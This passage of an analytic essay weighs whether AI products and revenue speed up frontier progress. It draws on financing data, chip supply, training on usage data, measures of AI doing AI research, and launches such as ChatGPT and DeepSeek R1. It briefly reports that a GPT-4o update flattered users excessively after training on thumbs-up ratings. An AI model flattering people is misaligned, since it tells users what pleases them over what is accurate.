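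OpenAI depends much more on investors. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion and its operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to unaudited figures from the Wall Street Journal cited in Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that anonymous sources told The Information OpenAI would burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. They also said OpenAI expected revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion for 2026. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for computing power in 2026 at about $50 billion, so even if OpenAI spent all its revenue on computing power, it would still be about $15 billion short.

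Customers, investors and suppliers are sometimes the same companies. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, 2026). Amazon and Nvidia helped lead a $122 billion funding round for OpenAI in March 2026. The money these companies invest came from profits on online shopping, advertising or earlier chip sales, and some of it returns to them as payments for chips and cloud services.

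The large cloud companies pay for most of the data centres. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their planned capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that pace. If they paid all of it to the cloud companies, it would cover about 15% of that spending. Most of the rest comes from the cloud companies' other business. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw down savings, borrow or raise money in other ways.

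Today's AI customers pay for only a small part of the hardware companies are building. Cloud companies are building it mainly because they expect far more revenue later, as in the growth models where investment comes years before the returns.

How much an extra dollar of revenue buys also depends on whether money is what limits the developer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing power. If a company has $131 billion in the bank but not enough chips, revenue from a new customer such as a law firm won't let it do much more research next month. The 36 cents in the budget is an average, and it is probably too high for an extra dollar at such a company in the short run. The extra dollar may matter more when the company decides how many chips to order for 2029.

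### Whether demand creates chips or only uses them up

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term deals for computing capacity, roughly half its computing bill for the quarter. It blamed these deals for most of its return to a loss, because the capacity was much more expensive than what it buys for several years at a time. Its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.72 in the third. These prices suggest that Anthropic was bidding for existing chips that others also wanted.

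AI chip production couldn't grow quickly in 2025 because high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging were in short supply, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. High-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor. Factories could make enough of the processors themselves. Memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in 2026. Part of that rise may be due to newer chips having more memory, so it isn't an exact measure of the shortage.

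Finished chips also need electricity. The head of a cloud infrastructure company told the Wall Street Journal that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for", according to Tech Brew. During such a shortage, a new product can raise what developers pay for computing power without increasing the world's supply of chips that year.

Even so, supply has been growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity to run AI agents, which Epoch AI measures by memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed, grew 4.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom supplies, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the computing power shipped doubled.

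Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Cheaper inference doesn't necessarily close the gap, because people use more of it when the price falls. Axios describes total spending on computing power as still rising even though the cost per unit was dropping steeply.

We can't tell from these growth rates how many chips would have existed without AI products. Anthropic's orders are better evidence because they closely followed its revenue. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the middle of 2026, and it later signed about $245 billion more. Suppliers will deliver some of this capacity in 2027 and some between 2028 and 2031. A contract for existing chips mostly determines who gets them, but a contract for delivery in 2030 gives the supplier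 time to build memory lines, power plants and perhaps chip factories.

The effect of demand therefore changes over time. For the first year or so, extra demand mainly moves chips from one user to another and raises the price. After that, the data centres that companies planned in response to the demand begin to open. Chip factories take longest, four to five years by Epoch AI's earlier estimate. Over that period, the evidence fits well with the objection that using hardware causes people to build more of it.

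### Is there an unused stock of hardware?

Few good AI chips are idle at the moment. Anthropic would hardly have accepted a quarterly loss to rent chips at high prices if cheap ones had been available. So if "hardware overhang" means unused chips, there is almost no overhang for integration to use up.

The phrase has a broader meaning for training, because it includes chips that developers could take away from other work. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 trained on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 384,000 H100s by the end of 2024. If OpenAI had used all of those chips for the run, it might have trained on four to ten times as many, but it would have had none left for its customers or experiments. By the end of 2025, it had the equivalent of about 1.74 million.

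Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and concludes that the leading developers together use less than half. Others use the rest for things like choosing advertisements and running smaller models for cloud customers. The Colossus deal suggests that a developer or government with enough money to outbid these users could take over many of their chips fairly quickly.

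Integration reduces this slack only when the chips end up being used for research. If Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX to answer programmers' questions, it can more easily divert them to training because it already has access to them. The same chips can switch between serving customers and training a model within a day. A successful product can therefore increase the amount of training a developer could start at short notice, whereas people who talk about using up an overhang hope to reduce it.

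Products also add to the overhang as AI Impacts defines it, the number of copies of a powerful system that could run at once. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 will have enough memory to run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models.

Over several years, the amount of computing power available depends on contracts that companies are signing now. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, and it expects to incur half of that before December 2030. How much this capacity matters depends on when powerful AI arrives, as is also true of new chip factories.

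The largest stock of unused chips would probably appear if customers lost interest. Anthropic can cancel the SpaceX deal at 90 days' notice from early 2027, but most of its other large contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses the chips. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so its owner would save little by switching it off. As long as Anthropic could still pay its bills, its researchers would have far more chips than they had planned for.

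## Whether products and their users feed back into AI research

Apart from bringing in revenue, products can feed back into research through usage data and as tools for the developer's own researchers.

### From a correction to a training example

Suppose a lawyer tells the contract reviewer that it missed a risky clause. If the developer is allowed to train on the exchange, its staff can write a better answer and fine-tune the model on it. They can also pay raters to compare several answers and use the comparisons for RLHF. Or they can notice that the model often misses such clauses and hire lawyers to write new examples, in which case the customer has helped even though none of their text enters the training data.

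AI developers can use feedback on code more easily than feedback on contracts. Each time a programmer accepts or rejects a model's edit, the AI developer gets a label it would otherwise have to pay for. A bug report can also become a practice environment for reinforcement learning. The AI developer saves the program as it was before the fix, gives the model the report, and runs the program's tests on each attempt. Contracts are harder to turn into practice environments because most doubtful clauses never reach a court, and a ruling on those that do may take years.

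Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, described in September 2025 how it trains on its own usage. One of its models, Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit. In Cursor's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, a suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

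so the model learns to make only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Some of this gain probably came from staying silent at the right moments, which makes the editor nicer to use but doesn't make any model better at programming.

OpenAI got a larger gain from InstructGPT in 2022. It took prompts that customers had typed into a test page for its models, paid contractors to write and rank answers, and trained GPT-3 on the results. Raters preferred a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Versions that OpenAI trained on public collections of language tasks did worse on customers' prompts, so knowing what people actually ask seems to have helped. But the contractors wrote the answers, and OpenAI got enough prompts from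 far fewer customers than ChatGPT has now.

User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people excessively. The company later said a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Developers' terms keep a lot of usage data out of training. Since 2023, OpenAI's default has been not to train on what businesses send through its programming interface. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms to let it train on chats and coding sessions from people who allow it, but the change didn't cover business customers or companies that build on its interface. Under terms like these, developers don't train the next frontier model on the lawyers' corrections by default. The legal-software company could still use the corrections to fine-tune its own model if its clients agree.

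*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes the data channel in its model of AI progress. Better AI models increase economic activity, which produces more data, which improves the next models. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, so nobody can say how strong the effect is. Some researchers think that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, which would make the effect strong. Others think that new algorithms mostly let developers get more out of the data they have. AI systems may also learn to design practice environments themselves, and developers would then need fewer examples from customers.

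### What programmers gain from coding tools

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random for each one whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

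The programmers in the trial knew their projects very well, which left less for an AI to add, and the models they used are now old. The trial is still important because it shows that programmers can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up at all, and most later figures come from asking people.

By February 2026, METR (2026) had newer data suggesting a speed-up, but the experiment had become harder to run because some programmers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so leaving them out would understate how useful it is. In a METR survey published that May, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

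Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure, about fourfold, in a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research a lot before it can do all of it.

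### What the companies count

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's own research AI does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives the definitions of the two most important levels in between. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

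Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic's own models did the rating. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

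Even if every rating is right, the index measures who does the work and is only weak evidence of how fast it gets done. A task can move from AL3 to AL4 because the researcher has stopped checking each step, and still take as long as before. Still, the rise from 1% to 26% in six months suggests that researchers trust Claude with much more than they used to.

In a sample week in July, safety research used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research. AI tools may therefore be helping safety research somewhat more than its share of the total would suggest, though one week is limited evidence.

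OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own measurements, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of inference a day at customer prices.

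An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded on tasks where it could determine the outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once. That fits the definition, which includes human direction, but an intern who needs help with tasks of this length is still some way from being a researcher. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

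In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's chart shows rising success rates, which seems to contradict him, but researchers choose which tasks to give the agents and get better at choosing. The agents could therefore succeed more often on those tasks without improving much on a fixed set of hard problems.

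### Why more code brings less than proportionate progress

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If coding takes up a share *p* of a project's time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole project goes

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. When coding is half the work, making it eight times faster speeds up the project by a factor of only 1.8. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, and that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

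Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, looked at what the eightfold figure implies. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, faster coding could raise total code output only so far. A commenter pointed out that if other work originally took half the time, output could at most double. For output to rise eightfold, coding must have taken up at least seven eighths of everyone's time. It's more likely that engineers now write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Another commenter described testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before.

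People's attention is also scarce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. But according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*, the agents spend about 80% of each session waiting for a person, so six agent-hours contain much less than six hours of work.

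Researchers have to test most ideas for improving a model by running experiments on chips, and AI companies already use far more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. If all the chips are already busy and each experiment needs a fixed number of them, designing experiments faster only makes the queue longer. At the other extreme, a cleverer researcher could do without most of the experiments.

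Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI and computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. If a company chooses its mix sensibly, a 1% increase in one input raises research effort by that input's share of the cost. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the shares stay the same, research effort rises by a factor of

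4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6.

The shares might not stay the same, and the limit on experiments could be much tighter. Whitfill and Wu used changes in relative prices to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. OpenAI says its researchers were running a record number of experiments per person by August 2026. Its supply of chips had also grown a lot, so we can't tell how much of the increase the agents caused.

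The best reply to the compute argument is that AI might choose better experiments. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. A researcher who skips more bad ideas needs fewer chips. AI can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, although code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

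A new algorithm may also need a bigger training run before it's worth anything. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used in training. With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 after that achieves nothing until someone builds a bigger computer. Real algorithms aren't this extreme, but progress does seem to have been faster at large scales than at small ones.

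Agents that work on their own have so far contributed less than agents that assist people. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare autonomous agents to robots that help to pick apples but reach only the low-hanging ones. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster over 82 steps, and METR estimated very roughly that each 1% speedup took a person 16 hours, or about $2,500. The Decoder reports that six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, made only small improvements to an already highly optimised version. The models might have done better earlier in the contest, when more easy improvements remained, but frontier developers also work on code that hundreds of people have already improved.

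### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

How fast the models improve is a better measure than code, because it already reflects every bottleneck. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out two months later and is the first outside study of this kind.

METR had access to Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With other uncertainties included, METR's range is 1.3 to 3. Growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and METR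 attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research. By that estimate, AI use alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one.

The table compares this with the other figures.

| What it measures | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' speed with Anthropic's latest model, October 2026 | Up to 12 | Informal polls on Slack |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 | Company records |
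| Productivity of Anthropic's staff with Mythos Preview | About 4 | Staff survey |
| Productivity of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 | METR's survey |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | 1.9 | METR's analysis of Anthropic's benchmark index |

The numbers cover different dates and starting points, but their order is what we would expect from Amdahl's law. People report large gains in the parts of their work that AI does well, while the models improve much more slowly.

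Anthropic's September statement and METR's result differ less than they appear to. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just under two, and its interval includes many values above and below two.

METR's estimate has some weaknesses. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, where AI has probably improved most, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. His worry is reasonable if other developers could use the same methods, and it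 implies he thinks published techniques affect frontier progress.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

If better models speed up research and research produces better models, progress might keep accelerating with no more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this, which in simplified form is

*r* × *u* × *k* > 1.

Here *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. When algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, a model gains *k* points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *k* is about 6.5. The last factor, *u*, is the extra research effort that each point brings, and it has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

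To estimate *u*, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the older model gave no speed-up and that research had since become four times as productive, the figure from Anthropic's staff. That works out at

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09,

or 9% a point. To reach 15% over those 16 points, productivity would have had to rise more than elevenfold. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

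The conclusion depends a lot on *r*. In one of the estimates they list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise *r* to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. On the other hand, the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes people's productivity, not research effort as a whole. If salaries are a third of the cost, the same gain comes to only about 3% a point. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

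In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

A loop can matter a great deal without sustaining itself. At 9% a point, *r* × *u* × *k* is about 0.56. Suppose an outside push, such as hiring more researchers, would have made algorithms 1% more efficient without the loop. With it, the better models help to find further improvements, and the total eventually comes to

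1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3%.

At 3% per point, the total is only about 1.2%. So METR's finding that progress has nearly doubled is compatible with a feedback loop that would fade if Anthropic stopped adding people and chips.

This also affects the clawback. As in GATE's equation, a head start in software shrinks less if better models increase research effort. A tool that speeds up AI research should therefore have a lower clawback than a contract-review tool that improves the same model's performance by the same amount.

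The calibration covers only what happens when AI researchers use AI. It leaves out the money and data that products bring in, partly because those effects are slower, so we can't use it to judge whether selling AI to law firms speeds up frontier progress.

### Tools for AI research and products for everyone else

Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding and AI research, and most of it from two companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Their condition for algorithmic progress to keep accelerating includes only the narrow abilities. A model that gets much better only at diagnosing patients or managing a shop's stock doesn't help anyone find a better training method.

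A little evidence comes from outside engineering. Wilmers and colleagues found that as Anthropic adopted agents, it processed more contracts and closed more sales per salesperson. They also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose when people took up new tools, though people may take up tools just when they have more work. These findings all come from inside an AI company. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

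No comparable measurements show that products for law, retail or medicine have improved a frontier model through the data they collect. Doctors' corrections might be very valuable for training, and consumers often ask chatbots about their health. But confidentiality and business terms limit the use of data from many professional products, and often nobody knows the right answer until long afterwards. Apart from the revenue they bring in, such products probably have a small effect on research.

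Even for coding agents, it isn't clear how much selling them helps AI research. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's spending per researcher on agents climbed steeply in late July, and guessed that this was when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he's right, the biggest increase came from a model that customers couldn't yet buy. OpenAI and Anthropic would very likely build coding agents for their own researchers even if they sold none. Customers do help by reporting bugs and paying for further work on the agents. A developer without customers might have worse tools for its own staff, but nobody has measured how much worse.

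An outside company has the most direct effect on frontier progress if it sells a product that researchers at frontier developers use and couldn't quickly build themselves, such as an agent that finds faults in large training runs. A general coding assistant has a weaker effect, because few of its users train frontier models and those who do have their own company's agents.

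## What happened after major launches and pauses

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The model behind it, GPT-3.5, had finished training early that year, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"*. Software companies could already pay to use models from the same family. OpenAI added post-training for conversation and put the result on a free web page. The launch was therefore closer to building a product on an existing model than to releasing a new frontier model, although OpenAI was also a frontier developer.

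ChatGPT's launch is the best natural experiment on whether products speed up frontier AI progress. In a natural experiment, something changes suddenly without researchers arranging it, and they compare what followed with what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe a world without ChatGPT, so researchers have to estimate it from what people were doing before the launch, or from groups the launch affected less.

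### Google, Microsoft and the money

Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. The New York Times reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had "upended" the work of several groups to respond (ITPro, *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*). *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (SiliconANGLE, 2022) describes a massive effort to close the gap with ChatGPT. Early in 2023, Google wanted to add generative AI within months to every major service with over a billion users, and it planned more than 20 AI products that year (The Decoder, *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, citing Bloomberg and the New York Times).

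Most of this was product work, and it took some people away from research. The change most likely to have sped up frontier models came in April 2023, when Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. The merged laboratory released its first Gemini model that December, a year after ChatGPT.

Microsoft announced a large new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, which newspapers put at $10 billion, and added an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine in February. The Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT launched, that the companies were already in advanced talks about more funding. ChatGPT's launch therefore can't have started the talks, though it may have made the deal bigger or quicker. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so ChatGPT's success did not contribute to the biggest advance of the following spring.

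Venture capital followed a similar pattern. Stanford's AI Index found that private investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while private investment in AI as a whole fell. Some investors had therefore moved money from other kinds of AI, and some start-ups had probably just begun to call themselves generative. Money that moves from driverless cars to language models can still speed up progress on language models. Investors were already interested before the launch, since two generative AI companies, Stability AI and Jasper, had each raised over $100 million in October 2022.

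Chip purchases rose later. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $3.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2023, $4.3 billion in the next quarter and $10.3 billion in the one after that. It reached $18.4 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2024. Most of the extra chips therefore arrived too late to train models released in 2023.

Researchers also switched to working on language models. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 17,000 papers on the subject and found that half of the first authors in 2023 were newcomers from other parts of computer science. Industry's share of the papers fell, mainly because Google and other large companies published less, sharing fewer of the improvements they found.

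Without ChatGPT, another developer would probably have released a popular chatbot fairly soon. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and was holding it back, and Google also had chatbots. If either company would have had similar success nine months later, ChatGPT brought the rush of money and people forward by at most nine months. Its effect on frontier models would be smaller, because part of the money was coming anyway and some of the time gained may have been lost later. That fits the estimates from Christiano and his critic, which ranged from one to sixteen weeks.

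### Share prices and a ban

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) ranked US companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the highest-ranked companies returned about 0.4% a day more than shares in the lowest-ranked. But most of the highest-ranked companies were ones that might save on labour by using AI, so their share prices reflect expected profits from adoption and are weak evidence about funding for training.

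*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases of frontier models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It ranks US companies by AI beta, a measure of how strongly a company's shares moved with AI over the previous 13 weeks. From the release date to five trading days later, high-beta shares beat low-beta shares by 1.73% on average. Adjusting for well-known patterns in share returns reduces this to 0.93%. For releases by less prominent developers, the unadjusted difference was 0.98%.

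So investors seem to value AI companies more highly after a release, which could make it easier to pay for the next model. But the link between valuation and funding is weak, because OpenAI and Anthropic weren't listed on a stock exchange at the time of these releases, and the largest technology companies could pay for most of their data centres out of profits. The study also looked at releases of new models, so it doesn't show how investors respond to a product built on an existing one.

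Italy allows a better comparison, because its data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked there for most of April 2023 while neighbouring countries kept it. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) compared Italian programmers with those in France and Austria, and found that Italians became less likely to release new software. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) also studied the ban, and found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Many Italians had started using tools that get round internet blocks. Comparisons between countries work for ordinary software, but frontier models come from a handful of companies that sell worldwide, so no country can serve as an unaffected comparison group.

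### Frontier models before and after ChatGPT

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is the longest record of frontier AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024, and the rate rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The date is uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the fit on random resamples of its data, the middle 90% of the dates ran from March 2023 to August 2024, all after ChatGPT launched.

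The data cover less than a year before the launch, too little to establish an earlier trend. The two fitted lines also smooth over uneven changes in the scores.

| Period | Best model at the start and end | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 to March 2023 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 7.2 | 7 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | 1.5 | 1 |
| April to December 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, o1 | 15.0 | 22 |
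| December 2024 to November 2025 | o1, Gemini 3 Pro | 11.7 | 13 |

The frontier, measured by the best model's score, hardly moved in the 13 months after GPT-4's release, while ChatGPT was bringing in money and people. GPT-4's score could be off by several points in either direction, so the true gain could have been larger. Rivals also spent much of that year catching up with GPT-4, progress that the best score doesn't measure. If ChatGPT's launch sped up the frontier, the effect took more than a year to appear.

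A delay like that is plausible, since developers could use chips that arrived in late 2023 to train models for release in 2024. But size alone doesn't explain the jump. GPT-4.5, a very large conventional model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 137. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored 142 two months earlier.

The arrival of reasoning models fits the timing of the acceleration better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress accelerated on three of the measures, and for those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024,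 compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

That later analysis counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so it mostly compares two periods. Any other change in late 2024 would produce the same gap. Developers were also spending more on inference and reinforcement learning at the time.

The April date may also be a few months too early. In the first analysis, Gemini 1.5 Pro has 132 points in May 2024. In the newer data, the May version has 127 points, and a version from September has 133. Moving that record to September would probably move the break closer to the release of the first reasoning models.

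Changes in the tests are another possible explanation. Most tests become too easy within one to three years, which is why Epoch AI's index combines many of them. *General capability*, a critique of such indexes, argues that how much improvement a point represents depends on modelling assumptions, much as a rise in IQ from 85 to 100 isn't the same improvement as one from 115 to 130. It also argues that the models influence which tests people make. If test designers moved towards problems that a computer can mark, and developers trained on similar problems, scores would rise faster than general ability.

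Epoch AI's own results give this some support. The three measures that sped up were mostly about maths and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. METR's time horizons also began growing faster in late 2024, but they depend heavily on programming tasks too, so they aren't a fully independent check.

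Most of the measured jump probably came from reasoning models, and some of it from tests that exaggerated the gains. We could credit ChatGPT with the jump only if we knew that its revenue and investors helped OpenAI develop reasoning models sooner. OpenAI had been training models to check maths solutions since 2021, so the idea predates ChatGPT. The extra money could still have paid for the chips and staff that turned the idea into o1, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much later o1 would have come without that money.

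The best reasoning models have kept improving in roughly a straight line on the index, so it doesn't show the later slowdown that a clawback might produce. This is weak evidence against a clawback, because spending grew enormously over the same period and may have hidden a slowdown.

### DeepSeek's cheap model

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, let anyone download it, and charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price for o1. R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, three points below o1. At a pace of 14 points a year, that gap put DeepSeek about two and a half months behind the best model.

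Investors initially expected AI to need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. But Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended that month to $39.1 billion in the next. Within two weeks of the share price fall, Alphabet and Amazon both announced much higher capital spending for 2025 than for 2024.

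People use more inference when it gets cheaper, so R1 may have increased total demand for chips. Sales alone can't show this, because customers had ordered many of those chips before R1 was released. We would need to compare orders placed just before and after the release, or find buyers who changed their plans because of it.

DeepSeek's effect on rivals is easier to see but just as hard to measure. Sam Altman said OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response, and on 31 January 2025 OpenAI released o3-mini, including to free users. But Altman had said in mid-January that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away, so DeepSeek can't have brought it forward by much. He also said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language models in years. DeepSeek may have influenced that decision more than the timing of o3-mini.

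OpenAI's response to Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025 has the same ambiguity. Altman declared a "code red" of his own and promised in a memo to release a new reasoning model the following week, Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and its Pro version scored two points above Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index. A company can't train a frontier model in a week, so this one must have been nearly finished. Competition can bring a release forward by weeks without bringing the next training run forward, but someone who looks only at release dates would count either change as faster progress.

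DeepSeek's R1 was a new model, so its release is mainly evidence about the effects of competition. It supports a claim about building products on existing models only if a successful product puts the same pressure on rivals. ChatGPT put that pressure on Google, but a contract-review tool wouldn't.

### When OpenAI stopped some training

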